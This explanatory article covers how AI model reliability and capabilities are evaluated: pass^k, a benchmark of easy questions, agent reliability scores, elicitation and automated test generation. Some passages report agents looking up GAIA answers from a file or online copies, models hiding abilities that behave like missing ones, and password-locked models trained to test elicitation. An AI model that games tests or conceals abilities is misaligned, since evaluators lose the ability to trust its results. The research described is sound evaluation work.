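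But random sampling can't explain what Zhou and colleagues found, because they had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which removes nearly all the variation between runs. Some of the errors depended on wording. In their example, a model might fail when told to add 3913 and 92, but succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Such an error is repeatable, but it is effectively random to a user who doesn't know which wording will fail.

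GPT-5's failures appear to be a mixture of random errors and instructions it consistently gets wrong. If each version of an instruction had an independent 96% chance of success, GPT-5 would have followed all ten versions only 66% of the time. If certain instructions always failed and the rest always succeeded, the figure would have stayed at 96%. The actual figure was 88%, somewhat closer to the second case. For Qwen3-32B, independent errors would give 16%, and the actual figure was 40%. These comparisons assume that the ten versions were about as hard as the originals, but they are decent evidence that failures cluster on particular instructions.

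If failures cluster, testers should use many different instances and look for what the failed ones have in common. Repeating the same test will mostly reproduce the same errors, and a majority vote may only make a wrong answer look trustworthy, as it did with Veo 3's rotations. Testers also need a description of difficulty that fits the model. In later work on general scales, Zhou and colleagues argue that a task makes several separate demands, so one task can need more reasoning and another more knowledge, and neither is harder overall. An assessor, a separate predictor of success, could then learn which demands lead to failure.

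When errors are random slips, testers can't predict where the next one will occur. They have to measure the error rate over repeated runs, and users have to check the answers or accept that rate. But in this case success on a hard task can be good evidence about easier ones, provided that the hard task is made up of them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of scoring ten simple additions as a single problem, which is harder only because there are more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets all ten right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it must get each one right about 99% of the time.

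A contract with an awkward end date is not made of plain contracts in this way, so the company has to test both. Suppose it has 950 plain contracts and 50 awkward ones, and the model gets 2% of the plain ones and 20% of the awkward ones wrong. The model will make 19 mistakes on the plain contracts and 10 on the awkward ones. A test of only awkward contracts would miss the larger group of mistakes, which are in the contracts a busy lawyer is least likely to check.

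## How is reliability on a single task measured?

Suppose the company gives a model the same contract six times, and the model gets the dates right five times. Its accuracy on that contract is five in six, or 83%. Someone who will run the model on the contract only once needs no other figure. But a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best needs only one success, while an airline whose chatbot answers the same question all day needs every answer to be right. Evaluators have a measure for each case.

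### At least once, or every time

The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If an evaluator runs an instance n times and the model succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For the contract, n is 6 and c is 5. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. With only one failure among them, no pick can consist entirely of failures, so pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 picks leave the failure out, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

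| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

Pass@4 stays at 1 even if three of the six runs fail, but a single failure lowers pass^4 from 1 to 1/3. These figures are rough for a single contract. If the true chance of success on each run were exactly 5/6, the chance of four successes in a row would be (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48, rather than 1/3. The formula is right on average over many instances, so evaluators report its mean over a whole benchmark.

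Comparing pass^k with ordinary accuracy also helps distinguish steady failures from random slips. For the model that got 90 out of 100 plain contracts right on a typical run, pass^4 is 90% if it always fails on the same ten, but 66% if it fails on each contract one time in ten. A company that runs the model once on each contract will get the same number of wrong dates on average either way.

### What 300 successes prove

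A test without a single failure still only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

which is known as the rule of three. After 300 independent trials with no failures, the limit is 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still get through all 300 in about one test out of 20. That is why the company needed 300 contracts for each combination of language and difficulty. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. If the model fails once, the evaluator needs about 470 trials to reach the 1% limit, and after two failures about 630.

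The trials have to be independent. Running 50 contracts six times each also makes 300 trials, but if every contract either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information. Even if all 50 contracts succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. For a fixed number of runs, testing more contracts is better than repeating the same ones. If a tenth of all contracts always fail and the rest always succeed, running 600 contracts once each measures the failure rate with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3 points for running 100 contracts six times each. In practice, checked answers often cost more than runs, so a company that has only 100 of them may as well run each contract several times to learn whether the same contracts fail every time.

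The trials also have to resemble the work. If all 300 contracts came from one supplier, the 1% limit applies to that supplier's contracts.

### 544 easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied pass^k to questions that most people can answer in about a minute. Google DeepMind published the benchmark, which has 544 prompts, in November 2026. For example, a model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

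Kelly and colleagues started with model failures that people had shared on social media. They sorted these into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order, and wrote new prompts for each. Four people then tried each original prompt with no aid except a notepad, and the researchers dropped prompts that fewer than three of them solved. The researchers also wrote variants that changed the names, the layout or the picture but needed the same skill. They threw out nearly half of the remaining families of prompts because of faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers in the key. This left 136 families of four prompts each, covering 20 skills.

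They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. The strictest score is family pass^4, which multiplies the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family. It estimates how often a model would get all 16 runs right if it tried every prompt in the family four times. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Single run right (pass@1) | All four runs of a prompt right (pass^4) | All 16 runs in a family right |
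|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences in accuracy become large ones when every run has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures and lower Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. Because there are only 136 families, the scores in the last column are uncertain by about ±4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and by more for the others. The order of the leading models could easily change on a new set of prompts.

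### Steady failures and occasional ones

GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same prompts almost every time. Its accuracy is 97.8% and its pass@4 is 97.9%, so three extra attempts barely help, and about a dozen of the 544 prompts account for nearly all its failures. This is why its family score is 92.4%. If its failures were independent, the score would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent. It gets 68.7% of single runs right and its pass@4 is 83.6%, so it fails many prompts on one run and solves them on another.

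Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family scores, averaged over the 18 models, to prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half to prompts that it failed in only some runs. An unfamiliar order of difficulty and random slips therefore both seem to explain why models miss easy problems, in proportions that depend on the model.

They conclude that when the leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability, since almost every model solved nearly every family at least once. This is too generous, because a model gets credit for a family if it solves any of the four prompts in any of the 16 runs. It can fail one prompt every time and still count as able to do the task. For GPT-6.2 Astra, most of the difference between 100% and 92.4% comes from prompts it failed in every run. It may have the skill in general, but a user with one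 of those prompts would get a wrong answer however often they tried.

A model's result on one of the four prompts in a family is a poor predictor of its results on the other three. When one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed just one and got the other three right in all six runs. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 of 93.8% would give a family score of 77.4%, and its actual score of 80.5% is only slightly higher. So a model that answers one version of an easy question correctly six times in a row may still fail another version that a person would consider equivalent.

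Different companies' models often fail the same version of a task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with wrong answers in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three versions together produced only 11 failures. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found the answer unambiguous, so a faulty answer key is unlikely to explain the failures. A second model used to check the first is therefore likely to miss some of the same errors.

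### Pictures, and more time to think

Most of the failures involve misreading an image. Claude Fable 5.2, used as a judge, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to this, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element. Prompts with pictures make up 58% of the benchmark, which only partly explains the high share of image errors. The top nine models had family scores of 83 to 97% on text alone and 64 to 89% when there was a picture. A company whose contracts include scanned pages should probably test those separately.

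In another 8% of wrong answers, a model missed a changed detail and so solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Smaller models also sometimes made mistakes when following simple written procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, they worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

Most current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the models put into it. More effort helped a lot with symbols and text but very little with pictures. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision prompts.

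With more reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, although its average reasoning grew only from 14 tokens to 204. Its pass@4 was 97.9% at both effort settings, so the extra reasoning removed most of the occasional failures but did not reduce the consistent ones. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from extra effort. A reliability score therefore applies to a model at one setting, and a company that tests at high effort and then switches to low effort to save money can't rely on its test results.

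### Easy for whom?

Kelly and colleagues also compared the models with the people who had tried the prompts. Across 19 skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relation. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest skills, though people found them among the easiest.

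This comparison has some weaknesses. The human figures cover all 315 original prompts that had a full set of variants, while the model figures cover only the 136 that passed the later checks. The researchers had also chosen every prompt because some model failed it. People could not copy and paste, so some of their errors were clerical, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. But five earlier models that had tried all 315 prompts did best and worst in the same broad categories as the 18, so the difference in prompts can't be the main reason for the reversal.

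Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty predicted the errors of older models well. They compared prompts within a task, such as short and long anagrams, while the comparison here is mostly between tasks. A model can do worse on long anagrams than on short ones, as people do, and still do better on anagrams than on counting mugs. Within the exam, human agreement did not help predict which prompts the models would solve. The models did slightly worse on prompts that all four people solved than on those that three solved, though this is a narrow range of human difficulty.

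"Easy" is also relative. On the 136 original prompts in the final benchmark, the average person got 90.8% right in a single attempt, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher across all 544 prompts. Nobody asked people to answer four versions of a prompt four times each. If their errors were independent and equally common on every version, they would get all four right on one attempt each only 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score of 92.4% is therefore not evidence that it is less reliable than a person at these tasks. Its errors may still cause more trouble if they occur where people don't think to check.

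### Prompts chosen because models failed them

None of these scores measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the benchmark leaves out easy prompts. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong in at least one of four runs, and they applied the same rule to the variants with seven models.

Selecting prompts this way can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose someone writes 10,000 easy prompts and keeps as the benchmark the 500 that the panel of older models gets wrong at least once. A newer model then fails 11 of those 500, or 2.2%. If it gets the other 9,500 right, it fails only about 0.1% of the easy prompts overall. It may also fail some of the 9,500 in ways that the older models did not, but nobody has tested it on them.

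The selection of prompts is less of a problem for comparing models with each other. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting the prompts, so the prompts were not chosen to make those models in particular fail. A Google model graded the answers, which might have favoured Google, but OpenAI's models took the first two places. For the contract company, the method is more useful than the scores. The company could write three harmless variations of each test contract, run each version several times, and check whether the dates stay correct.

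### Four parts of reliability

Agents are harder to test than models that answer a single question. An agent takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a database, and may reach the right result at ten times the usual cost, or break a rule on the way. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as several properties. They propose 12 measures in four groups. The main ones are:

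| Property | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task end the same way? | average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive faults, format changes and rewording? | accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match the result? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
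| Safety | How often and how badly does the agent break rules? | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

The consistency score also measures whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and whether its costs stay stable. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

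Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

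Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats. Rewording a request often did more harm, and recent models were only modestly better at handling it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more. Where they could, the researchers turned off random token selection, which they warn may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

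Outcome consistency is high when an agent nearly always succeeds at a task or nearly always fails. Suppose an airline agent should approve a refund request and is run five times. If it approves the request in three runs, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, for that task. Four approvals give 0.36 and five give 1, but no approvals also give 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, which gets 12.9% of answers right, has an outcome consistency of 0.84. The agent with the highest reliability score, which gets 68.5% right, has the same outcome consistency.

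Measuring consistency this way is useful because someone who knows that an agent always fails at certain tasks can avoid giving it those tasks. But the number is useful only alongside accuracy, because repeated failure raises it as much as repeated success does, whereas pass^k rises only with repeated success. With just five runs, it also overestimates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency by this definition is zero.

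The robustness formula can also mislead, because it compares overall accuracy before and after a change. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1, even though a user who needs the first ten can no longer rely on it.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* supported a weaker version of this conclusion. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability varied much less than accuracy, but the two rose together, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents.

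The range is narrow partly because of the formulas. Every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, and a weak agent gets credit for failing consistently, so even the worst agent's overall score is near 0.7, which leaves little room to improve. About three quarters of the difference between the bottom and top agents comes from predictability, and that score rises with accuracy even when an agent's confidence contains no information. For example, an agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. It is hard to say that reliability lags accuracy when the two have such different scales and partly measure the same thing.

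Outcome consistency is better evidence for the claim. Its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.43. The four most accurate agents all score above 0.8, but the least accurate one scores 0.80, and two agents with accuracies of 66.5% and 71.1% score only 0.69 and 0.71. Consistency also varies by task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, where it is also less accurate. Princeton reports that on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor, although both were clearly more accurate.

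Errors in a test can make an agent look more or less reliable than it is. While revising the study, the Princeton group found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers or look them up on copies of the benchmark online, and blocked both routes. They also found that the agents had been failing every task with a spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. The consistency formula would have given these uniform failures a perfect score.

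Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right needs no separate measure of reliability, but they point out that two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the exam results, ranking the 18 models by single-run accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by family score, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Ordinary accuracy was therefore nearly enough for choosing between models on easy questions, but it was much less useful for judging how often a chosen model would get through a long series of runs without a mistake.

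The exam also suggests that reliability can improve quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that was on neither panel used to select the prompts, got 87.2% of single runs right and had a family score of 54.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the first figure by about 11 points and the second by 38. Reliability seems to have improved more than accuracy mainly because a score that requires 16 successes is very sensitive to the last few errors. Both gains reflect the same drop in single-run failures, from about one in eight to one in 45, along with a tendency for the remaining failures to fall on the same prompts. These are short questions with one answer each, and the Princeton leaderboard does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or other models of its generation, so it is unclear whether agents' reliability on longer tasks has improved as much.

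## How do evaluators find abilities and failures that nobody thought to test?

Evaluators can measure reliability, with pass^k or any other metric, only on tasks that somebody has chosen. To find abilities and failures that nobody thought to test, they increasingly have models write the tests. A new test can cost as little as ten cents, so evaluators can run thousands, but the results are often hard to interpret. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in a way that didn't elicit it.

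### One failure proves little

Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, could carry out good strategies for robot-control tasks but almost never found them itself. *Skeptic* (2026) reports that it failed all 50 attempts at each of seven tasks, but succeeded in 342 of 350 attempts when it could use a library of strategies compiled by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. To make Qwen keep trying without that help, the researchers removed every claim that something was impossible from its own library and required it to try three different strategies before giving up, but it succeeded in only 9 of 350 attempts.

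Elicitation is the search for the prompt, tools or settings under which a model shows an ability it has. The simplest method is to change the prompt. Worked examples helped GPT-3 translate French, and better wording helped Veo 3 complete symmetrical patterns. Asking for reasoning steps lets a model build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer at once. Tools can make up for a weak skill, such as arithmetic. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists choosing the best of several answers and using a scaffold, a program that guides the model through steps such as planning and checking. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

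In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on the GAIA questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points higher than the worst on the harder of two levels. That figure excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Contrary to Starace's prediction, stronger models did not depend less on the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini often beat the full GPT-5.4 when only the smaller model had a scaffold.

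A tester also decides how much text a model may read and write before the test stops. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised this limit for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
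| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain rests on only 12 problems. These are also gains in capability rather than reliability, because a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got credit for its best one. In half of the attempts, it also received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without this feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

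Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out, but it can also teach new ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so most of the ability must already have been there. *Bits That Count* proposes measuring how much information a model absorbs in training. It finds that bringing out an existing ability can take as little as a few bits from a single example, while teaching a comparable new one takes orders of magnitude more.

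### When can a tester say that an ability is missing?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can never set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a task may succeed with a better scaffold or more training. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds that a model hiding an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so evaluators who rely on behaviour alone must assume the model is cooperating before they can conclude that it lacks an ability.

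Both points are right, but testers can still defend a narrower claim, such as that a model can't do a task with certain tools and a certain token limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really about a test configuration unless the tester reports how they tried to elicit those abilities.

This narrower claim is more convincing if giving the model more tokens no longer improves its results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. AISI is therefore trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing as the token budget increases. Results that have levelled off can still be misleading. On HealthBench, more tokens barely helped, but allowing the model several submissions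 did. However, picking the best of several graded answers raises a score even if the answers aren't improving.

If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, that is further evidence that the model lacks it. But *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) warns that fine-tuning can also fail because the training examples were poor, and suggests leaving a safety margin. Testers can also check their methods on a model known to have a hidden ability. If a method misses that ability, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only after a password, then tried to bring them out by other means.

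The company with the contracts doesn't need to go this far. If a model misses end dates with the prompt, tools and token limit that the company will use, the company has a problem even if another set-up would work. Spending an afternoon trying examples and different wording may help, but the company never has to prove that the model lacks the ability. A developer who wants to rule out that a model can write malicious software needs strong evidence, because other people may try harder than the testers did.

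### A model that invents its own tests

In Automated Capability Discovery, the method of Lu and colleagues, one model (the scientist) writes tests for another (the subject). The two can be the same model. Each test is a short Python program containing several instances of a task, instructions and a scoring rule. The search repeats five steps:

1. It draws a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks and shows it to the scientist. The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
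2. The scientist proposes a new task, checks its own code for errors, and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject solves it.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the closest tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the proposal with these and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times, writing out its reasoning.
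5. The program scores the answers, or GPT-4o does if there is no single right answer. Tasks that the subject consistently solves count as capabilities, and ones it consistently fails as failures. The task then joins the archive.

GPT-4o tested itself for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters, including debugging code and interpreting legal texts. It solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it left out the last step. About a fifth of proposals were still passing the filter at the end, so the search was far from finished.

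In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores for GPT-4o's answers agreed with their verdicts at an F1 of 0.86. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because a judge that accepted every answer would get the same F1 if three quarters of the answers were right. Lu and colleagues found that the automatic judge was slightly lenient and agreed with people less on tasks they rated very difficult, though people are also more likely to misjudge answers to those tasks.

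A faulty task can be mistaken for a discovery, as in one example that Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units high. No object fits both views, yet GPT-4o's answer, a pyramid, was counted as a success.

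The results also depend on which model is the scientist. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 in that role and GPT-4o still the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them more abstract or creative. Some of the increase may come from a looser filter, since the scientist also decides which tasks count as new. But Claude covered most of the areas that GPT-4o had found as scientist and added others it had missed, so the first search was far from a complete map of what GPT-4o could do.

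### Choosing the most informative test

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) try to learn more from each test with a method called Active Learning for Capability Evaluation. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities, such as solving linear equations, and write about 109 problems for each ability, 8,529 in all. An embedding model turned the description of each ability into 512 numbers, which a second program reduced to a position on a two-dimensional map. Related abilities mostly ended up close together.

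The method then fits a function from position to score, using a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar scores, and for each untested point it gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty. A common formula for the similarity between two points is

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between them and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. If only one point has a score, and that score is exact, the variance at another point is 1 − k², on a scale where it was 1 before any testing. An untested ability close to the tested one, with k = 0.9, has a variance of 0.19. For a distant one with k = 0.1 it is 0.99, so testing the distant one would be more informative.

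Afkanpour and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the next ability to test. One picks the ability with the highest variance. The other picks the one that would most reduce the average variance over all untested abilities if tested, which favours abilities with many untested neighbours. After each test, the method refits the function and chooses again. The variance formula uses the abilities' positions on the map but not their scores, so both rules spread tests across the map instead of concentrating on areas where the model has done badly.

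To measure the error, they set aside half of the 78 abilities and predicted the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini on them, starting from two tested abilities and adding more one at a time. Prediction error fell in much the same way under both rules, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. They present these results as curves, without giving figures for the remaining error or for how many tests the method saves compared with choosing at random. Skipping an ability saves about 109 problems, so the savings could be large, but this experiment is too small to establish them.

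The generated problems were mostly sound. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of them by hand, and of the 159 that the automatic check had accepted, only one had a wrong solution. The automatic check had rejected 14 good problems, which would make the test too easy if those were the harder ones. Many of the problems for a given ability were similar, so 109 of them provide less evidence than 109 varied ones would.

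The weakest part of the method is the assumption that nearby abilities have similar scores. A task's position on the map depends on how people describe it, and a model may perform very differently on two tasks with similar descriptions. The fitted function could therefore predict success, with some confidence, on tasks where the model has an isolated weakness, such as Finnish invoices. The assumption is safer for average scores over many problems than for scores on single problems, because a model can fail one version of an easy question and solve the others.

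### Searching for failures

Later systems concentrate on areas where a model has already gone wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from existing benchmark questions and have GPT-5.2 write new ones, either on a different topic or as close variants of a question already tried. The new questions form a tree, and the search decides which branch to extend by computing

failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

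where n is the number of times it has extended that branch, N is the number for the parent branch, and β sets how much weight to give to exploring. Suppose β is 1 and N is 22. A branch with 8 failures in 20 tries scores 0.79, while one with no failures in 2 tries scores 1.24, so the search goes to the second, which it has hardly explored.

Huang and colleagues ran this search on 12 models for less than ten cents per test. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the 108 failures they grouped from the search formed 10 clusters, while 121 failures from existing benchmarks formed only 4. The model got 36 to 46% of the new questions wrong, depending on the benchmark the search started from. The search was looking for questions the model would get wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

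They also found that grouping failures by question wording puts together mistakes that share a topic but have different causes, so they added a description of each error before grouping. This finding supports the doubts about maps based on descriptions alone.

In November 2026 several of the same researchers extended the approach to agents in *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They tested 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it in 347 generated environments. They collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of what went wrong, such as an agent that plans a step but never takes it, or one that keeps researching until time runs out without writing the file.

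For some failures, ProbeAgent also tests whether its explanation is right. For example, if an agent calculates a total but doesn't save the report, the explanation might be that the agent tends to stop once it has the answer. ProbeAgent then builds new tasks with different data and formats that also require a saved file, and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. It tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each. For 48 of them the mistake never recurred, and for only 20 did it recur in at least two thirds of the tasks. Some of the 48 original failures may have been random slips. Even so, a plausible explanation of a single failure is a poor basis for deciding which tasks not to give an agent.

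ProbeAgent's records also show that models often write bad tests. Over 1,451 rounds, an automatic check rejected 349 candidates because a reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the work. In 323 rounds, the scoring program didn't check the outcome specified in the instructions. The reviewer may have been wrong about some of these, but it rejected a far larger share than the 8% of GPT-4o's tasks that people considered invalid. Tests for agents are harder to write, and the people in that survey only read the tasks and answers, without looking for ways to cheat.

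### Blind spots that models share

A model that writes its own tests may leave out the tasks it handles badly, and may make the same mistake in the answer key as in its answers. If it misreads a scanned date, it could put the wrong date in the key and then mark its wrong answer correct. Calculating the key with a program avoids these shared mistakes in tasks like arithmetic, but it doesn't work for tasks like interpreting a contract.

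The results with Claude as the scientist suggest that having several models propose tests helps. Training a model for the job may help too. *Differences That Matter* (2025) reports that a model trained to find errors in an image-reading model exposed far more of them than one that had only been prompted. But models from different companies shared failures on Humanity's First Exam, which suggests that a panel of models can have the same blind spots. People can find some of what the panel misses, as in the social media posts behind that exam.

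Evaluators can roughly estimate how much they have missed by comparing the results of two searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If each search finds 10 kinds of failure and 2 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 2 = 50, of which the searches have found 18. This assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same failures, the true total is higher than the estimate, and if one was designed to avoid what the other covered, it may be lower. Huang and colleagues found little overlap between ProbeLLM's clusters and those from existing benchmarks, so both probably missed a lot.

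For the contracts, the company could ask several models to suggest unusual ways of stating an end date and have a lawyer write the correct answers. It could also add to the test every date that staff later have to correct. When the model gets one wrong, the company can do what ProbeAgent does and test a few more cases with the same feature, in this case newly written contracts, to find out whether all contracts with that feature need a human reader.

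## Can success on a new task be predicted from what the task demands?

The company can't test every contract in advance, but it could save a lot of reading if it could predict whether the model is likely to get a new one right. One way is to rate how much of each ability an instance requires, measure how much of each the model has, and compare the two. The best-developed method of this kind is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou and colleagues posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026.

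### Eighteen scales

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for scoring an instance from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as understanding text, picking out relevant information, working out what other people believe, and reasoning about quantities or space. Five cover knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two measure atypicality (how unlikely the instance is to already appear in books or online) and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A 19th value, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

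The levels rise steeply. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues explain that at level *l*, a group of about 10ˡ people should have a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds. This implies that about 3% of people can meet a level-2 demand and 0.3% a level-3 demand.

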